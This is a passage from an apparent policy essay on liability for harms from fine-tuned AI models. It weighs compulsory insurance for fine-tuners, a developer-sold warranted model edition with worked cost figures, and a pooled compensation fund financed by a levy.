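Fine-tuners with little money may still not buy cover. The person with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. The law could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful when insurers can observe their care and less careful when they can't, and that it may keep people with few assets out of an activity altogether. That would be harsh on a physiotherapist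 who shares an image model as a hobby. Requiring insurance only from companies that deploy derivatives to customers would avoid most of that problem.

A developer could also sell a warranted edition alongside the free one. The weights would stay "as is" for everybody, but for a fee the developer would test a particular derivative and cover the harm if it fails. At the original test price, this would cost the developer an average of $7,000, with $5,000 for the test and $2,000 in expected harm. A manufacturer that would otherwise leave its model untested, and could pay for the harm itself, faces an expected loss of $10,000, so both sides would gain from any fee between $7,000 and $10,000. A manufacturer that can run the test itself would pay the fee mainly to avoid the risk of a $1 million bill.

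Such an edition would give the developer a direct financial reason to make its model's refusals survive fine-tuning. It would also attract the fine-tuners with the riskiest data, so the developer would have to inspect their training examples before setting a price. A company whose transcripts contain customers' private details might not be able to share them. The paid offers described earlier mainly cover infringement, which a supplier may find easier to price than a model's behaviour.

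Victims of an anonymous or bankrupt fine-tuner would still get nothing from these arrangements. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes pooled compensation alongside fault-based liability, and cites the American vaccine injury fund, which makes roughly 60% of its awards through settlements with no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund for AI harms could likewise pay an injured customer without deciding which company's training was to blame. If developers and commercial fine-tuners all paid the same levy into the fund, careful companies would subsidise careless ones, so the levy should be lower for companies that publish their test results.
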